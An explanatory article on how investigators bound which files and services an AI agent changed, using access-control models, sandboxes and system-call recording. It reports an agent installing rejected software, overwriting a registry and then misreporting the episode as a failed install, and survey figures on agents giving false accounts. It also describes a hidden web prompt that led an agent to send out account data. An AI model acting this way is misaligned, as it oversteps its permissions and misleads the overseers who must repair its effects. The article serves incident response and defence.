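# Determining which parts of a system an AI agent could have touched

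## What "could have touched" means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a shell command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result and outputs the next action. Agents write software and administer computers, often with all the permissions of the person who started them. When an agent has done something wrong, the people responsible for the machine need to know how far the effects go. Most of the methods for finding out are older than agents. They come from access control, logs of system calls, backups and snapshots, and graphs that trace an effect from one program to the next.

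Suppose an agent works on a company's server for 30 hours, and the next morning the production service malfunctions. That length is realistic, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 on seven test runs in which its models broke into outside systems, each taking roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone has to decide which files to check, which to restore from a backup, and whether to rebuild the whole machine.

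NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards institute's guide to handling security incidents, ranks determining an incident's magnitude among the hardest parts of responding to it, and warns that a superficial search can underestimate it. Its recovery measures range from replacing single files with clean versions, through restoring backups and rebuilding systems, to replacing the hardware when a highly skilled attacker's methods are not fully known. A team that can rule out less therefore has to replace more. If the team checks too little, a bad script stays in place and runs again tonight. If it restores the whole server from Sunday's backup, it also erases what people who had nothing to do with the agent have done since then.

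### Reading, changing and influencing

"Touched" is too loose a word for these decisions. An agent reads an object when data passes from the object to the agent. Reading leaves the object unchanged, so restoring it from a backup doesn't help, and if the data was a password, the owner has to issue a new one. An agent changes an object when it alters the object's state, for example by overwriting a file or deleting a database row. It influences an object when its actions alter what another program later does to that object. For example, if an agent edits a script that a different user's job runs at night, the job's output depends on the agent, even though no program the agent started opened the output file.

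A simple undo does not reverse an agent's influence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example that reverting a local file does not retract a release. Anyone listing the damage therefore has to list the release separately.

The reachable set is everything an agent could have changed, directly or through other programs, given its access. The changed set is everything whose state was different, at any time, from what it would have been without the agent. This includes a file that the agent altered and then restored, because a backup program or another user may have copied the altered version in between. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agent, so every practical method uses a stand-in for it, such as permissions, the order of events or the flow of data.

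The changed set is therefore something an investigator approaches from two sides. An upper bound is a set certain to contain the changed set if the stated assumptions hold; it may contain too much. A lower bound is the set of changes for which there is positive evidence; it may contain too little. With C for the changed set, L for a lower bound and U for an upper bound, and with sound evidence and true assumptions,

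L ⊆ C ⊆ U.

The team can leave everything outside U alone. Everything in L needs a repair, or at least a decision. Someone still has to examine the objects in U but not in L. The empty set is always a correct lower bound, and "the entire machine and everything it can reach" is nearly always a correct upper bound, so a correct method is useful only if it narrows the gap between the two. When several methods are combined, any one sound upper bound is enough to rule out the objects it excludes, and any one sound lower bound is enough to confirm the objects it includes. A correctly computed reachable set is itself an upper bound.

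### No evidence of change, and no possibility of change

A search that finds nothing adds nothing to the lower bound. It shrinks the upper bound only if there is a separate reason to think the search would have found any change. People easily confuse the two bounds, and a well-documented incident shows the consequences.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent with shell access at a University of Cincinnati research lab. The agent began installing a command-line tool that the lab had decided against six hours earlier. Within a few minutes it added 107 directories of "skills" (packaged instructions for agents), overwrote the registry file that listed the lab's own 17 skills, and installed one package system-wide. It then tried to install a second package as administrator, but the machine blocked the attempt.

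Eighteen hours later a second agent, which the lab used for oversight, found the system-wide package and removed it. It missed the directories and the registry, which were discovered only in a systematic review on the third day. For two days, the lab's list of changes held one correct item while 108 other objects were in the wrong state. The list was a sound lower bound on the changes but would have been badly wrong as an upper bound.

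The log shows that the system refused the second package because the agent's account had no administrator rights. If the agent had no other way to get those rights, the package never reached the system, regardless of how carefully anyone searched the disk afterwards. This is a good exclusion because a reviewer can examine that assumption directly.

The agent's own account was of little use. In its first message to the oversight agent, it described the episode as an installation that had failed because a dependency was missing. Cuadros and Maiga describe a single case, and the lead investigator both ran the system and analysed the incident, but the facts used here come from shell logs and a comparison of files.

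Agents' accounts of their own effects seem to be poor more generally. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, there was harm outside the agent's assigned project directory, so checking only that directory can miss harm. People write such reports when something has gone badly, so the figures don't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use.

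### Processes, files and the kernel

A process is a running program with its own memory. Existing processes create new ones. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page, the fork call duplicates the process that makes it. The original is the parent, the copy is the child, and the two have separate memory. The child then usually loads a different program. A single shell command from an agent can start hundreds of descendants this way. For example, a shell can start a build tool, which starts a compiler for each source file.

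The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the disk and the network and enforces permissions. A process can compute freely in its own memory, but to open a file, start another program or contact another machine, it has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Typical system calls are `openat` (open a file), `write`, `execve` (load and run a program) and `connect` (open a connection).

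Linux stores information about a file in a record called an inode, separate from the file's name. The inode includes the file's owner, permissions, size, number of names, and several timestamps. Because a file can have more than one name, a change made under one path also appears under the others. According to the Linux manual's *INODE(7)* page, writing to a file updates its modification time and its status-change time, while changing its owner or permissions updates only the status-change time. A file that was altered and then restored can therefore match its backup byte for byte and still have later timestamps. Those timestamps are evidence that something happened to the file, but not of what happened or which program did it.

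An agent can also change an object without opening it, by using a network socket or an access token. A network socket is a process's end of a connection to another program, on the same machine or elsewhere. A process with a socket to a database can send a request to the database server, which then writes to the database's files. An access token is a string that a remote service accepts as proof of permission. Any program that can read the token can use it to make changes on the service's computers.

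### Why "ran build.sh" is not enough

The harness is the program around the model, and the transcript is its record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how the harness builds this record. The harness starts a list of messages with its standing instructions and the user's request, and passes the list to the model. It extracts the tool calls from the model's answer, executes them, appends their output to the list, and passes the list to the model again.

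An agent can leave detailed but limited evidence of its actions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing disk images taken before and after each action. In OpenClaw's transcripts, every tool call has an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. A matching entry has the output, a timestamp and an error flag. Shell commands may also have a duration and an exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure.

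If an agent runs a build script, the transcript might contain the command `./build.sh`, a duration of 41 seconds, exit code 0 and some printed text. That isn't a record of the files the script touched, because a script can empty a directory without printing anything. Reading `build.sh` helps if the copy on disk is still the version that ran, but its commands start other programs, which have their own scripts and settings. Zhong and colleagues give the example of running `cargo build`, the standard build command for the Rust language, in a project with a malicious dependency. The person approving the command sees only `cargo build`, which looks harmless, but the dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, which grants access to other machines, and alters the user's shell configuration.

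Tools that watch tool calls as they happen have the same limitation. Prempti, released in May 2026 by the team behind the security monitor Falco, checks each call against a set of rules before the harness executes it. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, acknowledges that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti records `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`, but nothing that `./main` does. Seeing that requires records from the kernel, so *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) follows an agent's child processes from there.

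Some effects never pass through the agent's tools. A user's direct edit to a file leaves no entry in the transcript, as Gruber and Hilgert point out, and neither does a job that the operating system starts the following night. Rerunning the agent will not establish what it touched either. Even when they held conditions as fixed as they could, OpenClaw sometimes responded to a request for a reminder by creating a scheduled job and sometimes by editing a text file.

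### Ten objects on one host

An invented case lets readers compare methods against a known answer. In it, the agent works on one Linux server, under its own account, from 9:00 on Monday to 15:00 on Tuesday. Its task is to repair a failing build.

The agent edits a source file. On Tuesday morning it edits and runs the build script, whose child processes write a test log and add a package to a cache that other accounts also use. At some point the agent overwrites a notes file and later restores the old text. It reads a deploy token from a directory that the server's administrator has made read-only for the agent, and uses the token to change the configuration of the production service on a remote machine. The agent could also send requests to a local database through a socket, but never does.

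A scheduled job, which the agent did not set up, runs the build script every night at 2:00, writes a report and adds a timestamp to the database. It ran the old script on Tuesday and the changed one on Wednesday, eleven hours after the agent had stopped. On Monday afternoon, another user edited some of their own files, which the agent's account can neither read nor write.

| No. | Object | What happened | In the changed set? |
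|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source file | The agent edited it | Yes |
| 2 | Build script | The agent edited it | Yes |
| 3 | Test log | Child processes of the agent wrote it | Yes |
| 4 | Shared package cache | Child processes of the agent added a package | Yes |
| 5 | Notes file | The agent changed it, then restored it | Yes |
| 6 | Deploy token | The agent read it and could not write to it | No |
| 7 | Remote production configuration | The agent changed it by using the token | Yes |
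| 8 | Nightly report | The scheduled job wrote it with the changed script, after the run | Yes |
| 9 | Local database | The scheduled job added its routine timestamp | No |
| 10 | Another user's files | Their owner edited them during the run | No |

The changed set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8}. Objects 1 to 4 are the easiest to identify, though the transcript covers the test log and the cache only through the command that started the script. The notes file looks untouched when its text is compared with Sunday's backup. The production configuration is not on the server. The other user's files did change during those 30 hours, so a comparison of the disk before and after will wrongly flag them.

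The report and the database are the hardest pair to distinguish because the same job wrote to both, on the same night, after executing the same altered script. The agent's edit to the script changed what the job wrote to the report, but the job would have written the same timestamp to the database even if the agent had never run. A record of which process wrote to which object, and when, does not show this difference.

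The token still belongs on the repair list, even though its contents never changed. The agent has read and used it, and if the production configuration is restored while the token is still valid, the agent could change the configuration again the same way.

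## Capability-based access and the reachable set

In the example, the other user's files are easy to rule out because the agent's account could neither read nor write them. If the kernel enforced those permissions and no other program changed the files on the agent's behalf, the agent didn't change them. This conclusion doesn't require a log or transcript, and it holds however long the run lasted.

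Before an agent starts, the limits on its access give an upper bound on what it can touch. But programs constantly act on behalf of other programs, so a list of the files an account may write to doesn't include the files it can get other programs to write to.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an access-control failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler from a directory called SYSX and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the records.

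The user had no permission to write to the billing file. An investigator who listed the files the user's account could write to would have left it out, and the supposed upper bound would have been wrong. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence for SYSX, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler couldn't reject all file names in SYSX, since some users had good reasons to write there. The staff added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

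Ambient authority is permission a program has because of the account it runs under, without having to present anything. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues) gives the example of a web browser, which processes pages and images from untrusted sites while it has access to everything its user owns. An agent that runs under a developer's account likewise has access to everything the developer owns while it processes untrusted content.

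A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits specified operations on it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler, even if they know its name. Unix file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files, are similar to capabilities. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, reworks the case so that a launcher with few permissions opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

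Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different. Capabilities help an investigator because the references a program holds or can receive are a complete list of the objects it can act on directly. The investigator still has to look at other programs, however. If an agent has a capability to send requests to a database server, for example, the investigator needs to know what the server does with them.

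### Computing the reachable set

The reachable set includes objects the agent can change through other programs, so computing it takes several passes. The computation starts with the objects the agent can write to. Each pass adds every program that reads an object in the set or takes instructions from it, then whatever those programs can write to. The passes repeat until one adds nothing.

Credentials need a separate rule because an agent can gain access just by reading them. If the agent or any program already in the reachable set can read a password or token, the set should also include everything that the password or token lets its holder change.

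In symbols, let W(p) be the objects that a program p can write to, and K(p) the objects it could change with credentials it can read. Let U₀ = W(agent), and let Pₖ contain the agent and every program that reads or takes instructions from an object in Uₖ. Then

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ ⋃ { W(p) ∪ K(p) : p ∈ Pₖ }.

Every pass either adds an object or ends the calculation, so the calculation always finishes if the number of objects is finite. The result is called the closure.

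In the example, the agent's account can write to the source file, the build script, the test log, the package cache and the notes file. It can also change the database by sending requests through the socket. This gives U₀ = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9}. The agent can read the deploy token, which permits changes to the production configuration, so the next pass adds object 7. The scheduled job runs the build script. If the job's account can write only to the nightly report and the database, the same pass also adds object 8, and a further pass adds nothing from the list.

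The closure is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9}, which is the changed set plus the database. We don't need a log to exclude the deploy token and the other user's files. The closure includes the report, although the job wrote the report after the run. It also includes the database because the agent could have changed it, and permissions don't show whether the agent did.

This answer assumes that the owner of object 10 doesn't load packages from the package cache. If they do, a package altered by the agent could run with their permissions, and object 10 joins the set, leaving only the token outside. Listing every program that reads a given file is hard on a real server, and missing one can make the bound wrong. A safer method treats each account as a unit. If anything running under an account reads something the agent can write, the investigator adds everything that account can change. The resulting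 set is larger, but the investigator needs much less information to compute it.

The same calculation is useful before a run. Moving the token out of the agent's reach removes object 7 from the set. Giving the nightly job its own copy of the script, and of everything the script loads, removes object 8. The agent can reach the database through both the job and the socket, so the database stays in the set unless the administrator also closes the socket. With all three changes, the reachable set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the agent could still repair the build.

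The closure often includes too much because it treats any reader as if the agent controlled it completely. A program that counts the lines in a file will print a different number if the agent adds a line, but it won't start deleting files. An investigator who understands such a program can narrow the set. This is much harder when the reader is another agent, which may treat text in a file as instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists planting instructions in a document or web page, where an agent will retrieve and follow them, among the main ways to attack agents. If a second agent reads the first agent's notes file, the closure should therefore include everything the second agent can change.

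An agent's long-term memory raises the same problem across sessions. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a graph with one layer for the resources available to it, such as tools, code and stored memory, and another for its actions during a run. Memory belongs in the graph because text written in one session can affect actions in a later one. If the later session has wider permissions, the reachable set has to include what those permissions allow.

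### When permissions can change

The calculation so far used fixed permissions, but permissions can change during a 30-hour run as programs create files, owners share them and administrators grant access. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied whether we can always predict what access such changes can lead to.

The access matrix model describes a system by a matrix with a row for each subject (such as a process) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Subjects also count as objects, so a subject can have rights over itself or another subject. Commands change the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed sequence of operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. For example, one command lets a file's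 owner give another process the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could enter a particular right in a cell that didn't have it before.

No algorithm can answer this for every system. The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Harrison and colleagues built an access matrix that imitates any such machine:

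1. Each tape cell becomes a subject. Every subject owns the next one, which puts them in order.
2. If a tape cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right named X over itself.
3. If the machine is in state q, the subject at the head's position also has a right named q over itself.
4. Each possible move becomes a command that tests for the current state and symbol, replaces the symbol, and enters the new state at the neighbouring subject. If the head moves past the last subject, the command creates another one.

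The matrix goes through the same steps as the machine, and the right named after the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether that happens, so none can decide safety for every access matrix.

The main theorem rules out a general tool that computes exactly which rights an agent could have obtained. A tool that sometimes includes too many rights is still possible, and is enough for an upper bound. Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove individual systems safe. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, though deciding it probably still takes exponential time. It is decidable if each command performs only one operation, but they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the proof of how hard that last case is, in *The Foundational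 work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

In this model, an owner can give almost anyone a right, so a safety test that includes the owner nearly always finds a leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before the test. With an agent, the trusted subject might be a developer who approves requests for more access during the run. The investigator can leave the developer out of the calculation, but then has to add any access the developer approved.

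### The take-grant model

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, presents a model that researchers developed in response to the undecidability result. It fixes the rules for changing permissions in advance. A graph represents the system, and an arrow from x to y is labelled with the rights that x has over y. Subjects can act, and other objects cannot. Only four rules change the graph:

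- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and receive rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can delete its own rights over something.

In a graph that contains only subjects, p can acquire a right over q exactly when some subject s already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects p to s. For example, if x can take from y, y can still acquire a right that x has. First y creates an object and keeps take and grant rights over it. Then x takes from y the right to grant to that object and uses it to place the desired right there. Finally y takes the right from the object. If the chain also passes through objects, which cannot act, the conditions are stricter, but an algorithm can still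 check them in time proportional to the size of the graph.

The test assumes that every subject cooperates, which is sensible for an upper bound when an agent might trick other programs. Snyder also defines theft, in which a subject gains the right although nobody who had it at the start grants it to anyone. The conditions for theft are narrower, though an owner may still unknowingly help the thief in some other way.

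The scheduled job in the example never gives the agent any rights, so these rules alone would miss the nightly report. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reviews further rules for information that flows without a transfer of rights. The agent can write to the build script and the job can read it, so information can flow from the agent to the job. It can then flow from the job to the report, because the job can write to the report. The report (object 8) therefore enters the closure through two flows of information. The production configuration (object 7) enters through a take, in which the agent acquires the right to change it from the token. The closure is an upper bound because, like Bishop's model, it treats every possible flow as one that happened.

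### A proved limit: seL4

These models describe permissions, but ruling out a part of the system also requires a kernel that enforces them. seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, requires a capability for access to every object. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proves a limit on what a component of an seL4 system can change. The proof is machine-checked and extends to the kernel's C code.

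The designers of a system first write a policy. They give every program and object a label, usually one label per component, and state which rights each label has over the others. Let A(s) be all the authority that actually exists in state s, translated into these labels, and let P be the policy. A(s) includes capabilities, shared memory and messages that a program is waiting to send. If A(s) ⊆ P before a call to the kernel, and the policy meets certain conditions, two things hold afterwards:

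- **Authority confinement:** A(s′) ⊆ P also holds for the new state s′.
- **Integrity:** every difference between s and s′ is a change that P permits the running component to make.

If the changes from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂ are both within the limit, so are the changes from s₀ to s₂. A component's bound for one call therefore holds for any number of calls.

Sewell and colleagues use the example of a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks and has to keep the networks separate. Its router is an entire Linux system, far too large to verify. The theorem shows that the router's effects are limited to its own label and the connections in the policy, regardless of what the Linux code does. The same argument would apply to an agent running in the router's place.

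The conditions on the policy exclude some components. The policy cannot give one component complete control over another with a different label. If one component can pass capabilities to another, the policy has to treat each as controlling the other, so they need the same label. The device's small manager program, which starts new routers and connects them to networks, has too much authority for the theorem to apply, so someone has to verify its behaviour separately.

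The bound is also coarse, because a component may change anything under its own label. If the example's whole server ran as one Linux component on seL4, the theorem could rule out effects on other components of the same machine, but it couldn't distinguish the agent's source file from the other user's files.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and the code that manages its caches. The proofs also assume that devices with direct memory access don't overwrite the kernel. Timing leaks matter for the secrecy proof but not for the integrity proof. The proofs apply only to the builds listed on the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* page and, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), currently cover only systems using a single processor core.

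seL4 has no file system, network software or device drivers of its own, and Heiser acknowledges that it is not easy to use in practice. An agent that needs a shell and a compiler will usually run on a more conventional system.

### Limits on ordinary systems

Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. A process enters capability mode through a system call. It cannot leave this mode, and all its descendants inherit it. The process can no longer open files by their ordinary paths or freely contact network addresses. It has to use file descriptors, each with a list of permitted operations chosen from about 60. A descriptor for a directory gives access to the files below it, and the kernel refuses paths containing "..", which could lead back out.

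The closure starts from whatever the process can change through its descriptors, including any it receives later. Capsicum's library sets up a channel through which another process can pass in more rights during the run, so someone has to record what goes through it. The investigator has to trust the FreeBSD kernel and every program that can pass in descriptors.

The slowdown is small. Watson and colleagues measured system calls a few percent slower than normal, and a fixed delay of 2.4 milliseconds for the compression program gzip. The bigger drawback is that programs need changes, about ten lines for the network tool tcpdump and 100 for the Chromium browser. That is awkward for an agent that might run any program installed on the server.

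Landlock, a facility in the Linux kernel, works with unmodified programs. A process can use it to restrict its own access to directories, network ports and some administrative powers (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). Child processes created afterwards inherit the restrictions, and no process can remove them, only add more. A harness could therefore restrict itself before starting the agent's shell, and the limits would apply to every compiler and script that the shell starts. The kernel still enforces its usual permissions, so Landlock can only make the starting set smaller.

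A Landlock configuration alone doesn't prove that the limits were in force. The kernel denies only the kinds of access that the process asked it to control, and older kernels can control fewer kinds. Landlock's interface added restrictions on TCP connections in version 4 and on UDP in version 10. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever the kernel supports, and his sample code runs unrestricted if Landlock is missing. This lets programs work on more machines, but the investigator needs evidence of which version was running and whether the restriction succeeded.

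OverlayFS, which containers often use, combines several directories into one merged view. A Landlock rule on one of the underlying directories doesn't restrict the merged view.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network, but it normally shares the host's kernel. The starting set includes the container's own writable files, any host directories the operator has attached, and any sockets or network services it can use. If the operator attaches a socket for a service that can start programs as administrator, the closure may include the whole host. Even without such a socket, the bound depends on the host's entire kernel working correctly. Heiser estimates that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and counts about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

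A micro virtual machine is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that gains full control of that kernel still has to get past the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. The bound on what the agent could have touched covers the virtual disk, shared directories and everything reachable over the network. To rely on this bound, the investigator has to trust the separating software and the hardware, but not the kernel inside the virtual machine.

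Several coding agents come with sandboxes built from mechanisms like these. To compute a bound, the investigator needs the sandbox's settings for the run being investigated: the directories the agent could read and write, the network destinations and sockets it could use, and any commands a person allowed to run outside the sandbox.

### What makes the bound fail

A credential that nobody knew about can make the starting set too small. Suppose the agent finds a database password in an old configuration file. If the investigator computed K(agent) from a list of known credentials, everything that password gives access to is missing. Searching for credentials in all the files the agent could read helps, but it can miss some. It is safer to limit what the agent can read, or to block the network connections on which a stolen credential would be useful. Once the agent uses a credential at a remote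 service, the service may record only the account, which several programs or people might share.

Services that act on the agent's requests are also easy to overlook. A child process inherits its parent's Landlock restrictions, but a process that a service starts on request is the service's child and runs with the service's permissions. If the agent can ask a service to run any command, the closure has to include everything the service can change. Landlock can stop a process from connecting to certain local sockets outside its sandbox, but Salaün notes that the process can still send data through a socket it had already connected. An agent that connected to a service before the restriction applied may therefore still be able to send it requests.

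Finally, the enforcing software may have flaws, and even seL4 has needed repairs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault that let a program with enough permissions crash the kernel, and another that could corrupt one of another program's processor registers. Both affected verified configurations, in parts that had been assumed correct rather than proved. A third fault, in an unverified configuration, let a virtual machine and its supervising program together run their own code inside the kernel. An agent that can do this can bypass the permissions from which the investigator computed the closure.

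An exclusion should therefore come with the exact version and settings of the software that enforced it. If someone later discovers a flaw in that version, the investigator can check whether the agent had the access needed to exploit it and which objects have to go back into the upper bound.

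## Recording system calls

In the example, the local database stays in the upper bound because the agent's permissions allowed it to send the database requests. To find out whether the agent did, an investigator needs a record of the system calls (requests to the kernel) that its programs made during the run.

A record of system calls mainly adds to the lower bound. It can also remove objects from the upper bound, but only if the recorder covered every interface the agent could have used and kept every event.

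### One write, from program to log

Suppose the agent's shell starts a program that edits the source file.

1. The program calls `openat` with the file's path and a flag that requests write access. The kernel checks the permissions and returns a file descriptor, such as 3.
2. The program calls `write` with the descriptor, the address of the new text in its own memory, and the length of the text.
3. The kernel looks up the open file for descriptor 3, runs a security check and copies the text into the file.
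4. The kernel returns the number of bytes it wrote, or a negative number if the call failed.

A hook is code that the kernel runs whenever it reaches a chosen point. A recorder can put one at the start of a system call, at the security check, or at the end. A hook at the start can read the arguments but not the result, which doesn't exist yet. The recorder can save those arguments and combine them with the result that a hook at the end reads.

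The `write` call identifies the file only by its descriptor, the number 3, and doesn't include the path. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents a monitor for malicious machine-learning models. For each process, the monitor keeps a table of descriptors and their paths. It adds an entry when the process opens a file, then looks up the descriptor at each later read or write to find the path.

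The recorder must update this table when programs copy descriptors, or close them and reuse the numbers, so *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) also logs the calls that create or modify descriptors. Child processes also inherit open descriptors. When a script runs its tests with `> test.log`, the shell opens the log, and the test program writes to descriptor 1 without opening the file itself. If the recorder doesn't copy the table from parent to child, it can't match the write to `test.log`.

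Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* goes through a finished event from Linux Audit, the recording system built into the kernel. A user runs `cat` to read the SSH server's settings, and the kernel refuses. The event consists of four records with the same timestamp and serial number. These are the fields an investigator would look at first:

| Question | Field | Value in the event |
|---|---|---|
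| When did it happen? | Time in seconds since 1970, serial number | 1364481363.243, 24287 |
| Which process made the call? | `pid`, `exe` | 3538, `/bin/cat` |
| Which process was its parent? | `ppid` | 2686 |
| Which login did it come from? | `auid` | 1000 |
| Which file was it? | `name`, `inode` | `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`, 409248 |
| Did the call succeed? | `success`, `exit` | no, -13 (permission denied) |

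The login ID, `auid`, is very useful if the agent has its own login, because Linux sets it at login and every process in that session inherits it, even after switching to another account. But if a developer starts the agent from their own session, the two share an ID. The ID can also be unset. *Filename access*, a guide for the Linux monitoring tool Tetragon, shows a sample event in which a process in a container has the login ID 4294967295, the value for an unset ID according to the manual page *audit.rules(7)*.

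### Linux Audit and eBPF

With Linux Audit, the kernel compares system calls with rules that an administrator writes. It collects the details at the start of a matching call and writes the record at the end, according to Ubuntu's manual page for `auditctl`, the program that loads the rules. A rule can therefore select calls by their result, such as only those that succeeded. Audit once had a filter that ran at the start of calls, but newer versions move its rules to the filter that runs at the end.

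If the agent tries to open the read-only deploy token for writing and the kernel refuses, a recorder with a hook only at the start of the call would log the attempt in the same way as a successful open. An investigator might then add the token to the list of changed objects. A recorder with a hook on return can drop failed calls, as *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does, or keep them with their error codes. Failed calls are often worth keeping because they can show what the agent was trying to do, as the refused installation did at the University of Cincinnati.

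Audit's file rules record the access a program requested when it opened a file. They leave out `read` and `write` calls, which would overwhelm the log. If a program opens the source file for reading and writing but only reads it, the log looks the same as if the program had changed it. That log entry is enough to keep the file in the upper bound. To add the file to the lower bound, the investigator needs a logged write or a difference in the file itself.

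An empty Audit log may mean nothing was recording. Ubuntu warns that many systems install a default rule that makes every new process skip the audit rules, to avoid a small loss of speed.

eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel first checks that a program will finish and will access memory safely. eBPF programs can attach to the start or end of system calls and to many functions inside the kernel. Unlike Audit rules, they can keep tables between events, so they can track descriptors and processes themselves and discard irrelevant events before these leave the kernel.

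eBPF can also be much faster. Sekar and colleagues set Audit to log 80 kinds of system calls, including every read and write. A simulated mail server ran about eight times slower, and a script that repeatedly starts a small program ran about five times slower. On the same benchmarks, their own eBPF recorder had an overhead of 4.5%. eBPF alone doesn't explain the difference, because they found large slowdowns with other eBPF tools too. Their recorder uses much shorter records and sends them out of the kernel in batches.

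Microsoft has also moved the Linux version of its security software, Defender for Endpoint, from Audit to eBPF. The company cites less noise in the logs, fewer conflicts between the rules of different programs, and lower overhead when monitoring files.

### Finding the agent's events

A server's log contains events from everything that runs on it. To find the agent's events, a recorder can track the harness's process and all its descendants. It should start with the harness rather than the agent's shell, because the harness may edit files without starting another program. The tracked events then include the harness's own housekeeping, such as writing the transcript, which the investigator has to separate out by file path.

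Process numbers alone can't reliably link a process to the agent. After a process exits, the kernel can give its number to an unrelated one, so the recorder should also store when each process started. If a parent exits before its child, the kernel gives the child a new parent. The parent field in later records then no longer leads back to the agent, but a record of the child's creation still does. With such records, a background program that the agent started on Monday evening stays in the tree all night, even if the shell that launched it exited after a second.

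### Linking events to the model's output

The process tree shows that an event came from the agent, but not which of the model's replies led to it. AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, records both the messages to and from the model and the system events. The harness usually exchanges these messages over an encrypted connection, so AgentSight hooks the encryption library's functions for sending and receiving data, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, where the messages are readable. Other hooks record when processes start, open files or connect to the network, and a kernel filter passes on only the events from the agent's process tree.

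AgentSight uses process lineage, argument matching and timing to link these events to the model's replies. If a reply contains the command `./build.sh` and a descendant of the harness then runs `./build.sh`, the arguments match. For timing, AgentSight looks for events that follow a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. A second language model then checks the linked events for suspicious behaviour.

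If the build takes 41 seconds, most of its writes fall outside the time window, and the test log's name may not appear in the model's reply. Process lineage still links the writes to the reply, because the programs that made them descend from the `./build.sh` process.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an agent told to download and build a C project. The project's instructions led to a web page where a hidden prompt got the agent to read the system's list of accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, which covered the attack from the first page request to the final transfer, and the second model recognised it as an attack. In another test, six agents working together on a code repository produced 3,153 events after merging. These tests show that AgentSight can produce a readable account of a run, but they don't measure how often its links are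 right.

The published overheads come from running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured AgentSight again in *AgentLoupe*, using a newer version of Claude Code on similar tasks.

| Task | Zheng and colleagues, three runs | Bao and colleagues, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% (127.98 s to 132.33 s) | 4.5% (167.14 s to 174.70 s) |
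| Writing code | 4.9% (22.54 s to 23.64 s) | 2.5% (100.40 s to 102.90 s) |
| Compiling | 0.4% (92.40 s to 92.72 s) | 1.7% (23.00 s to 23.40 s) |

The 4.9% is a difference of 1.1 seconds, which could easily come from the model responding a little more slowly. Bao and colleagues note that on longer tasks, network delays and the varying number of exchanges with the model matter more than the recorder. The overhead is probably a few percent, but there are too few runs to tell which kind of task the recorder slows most.

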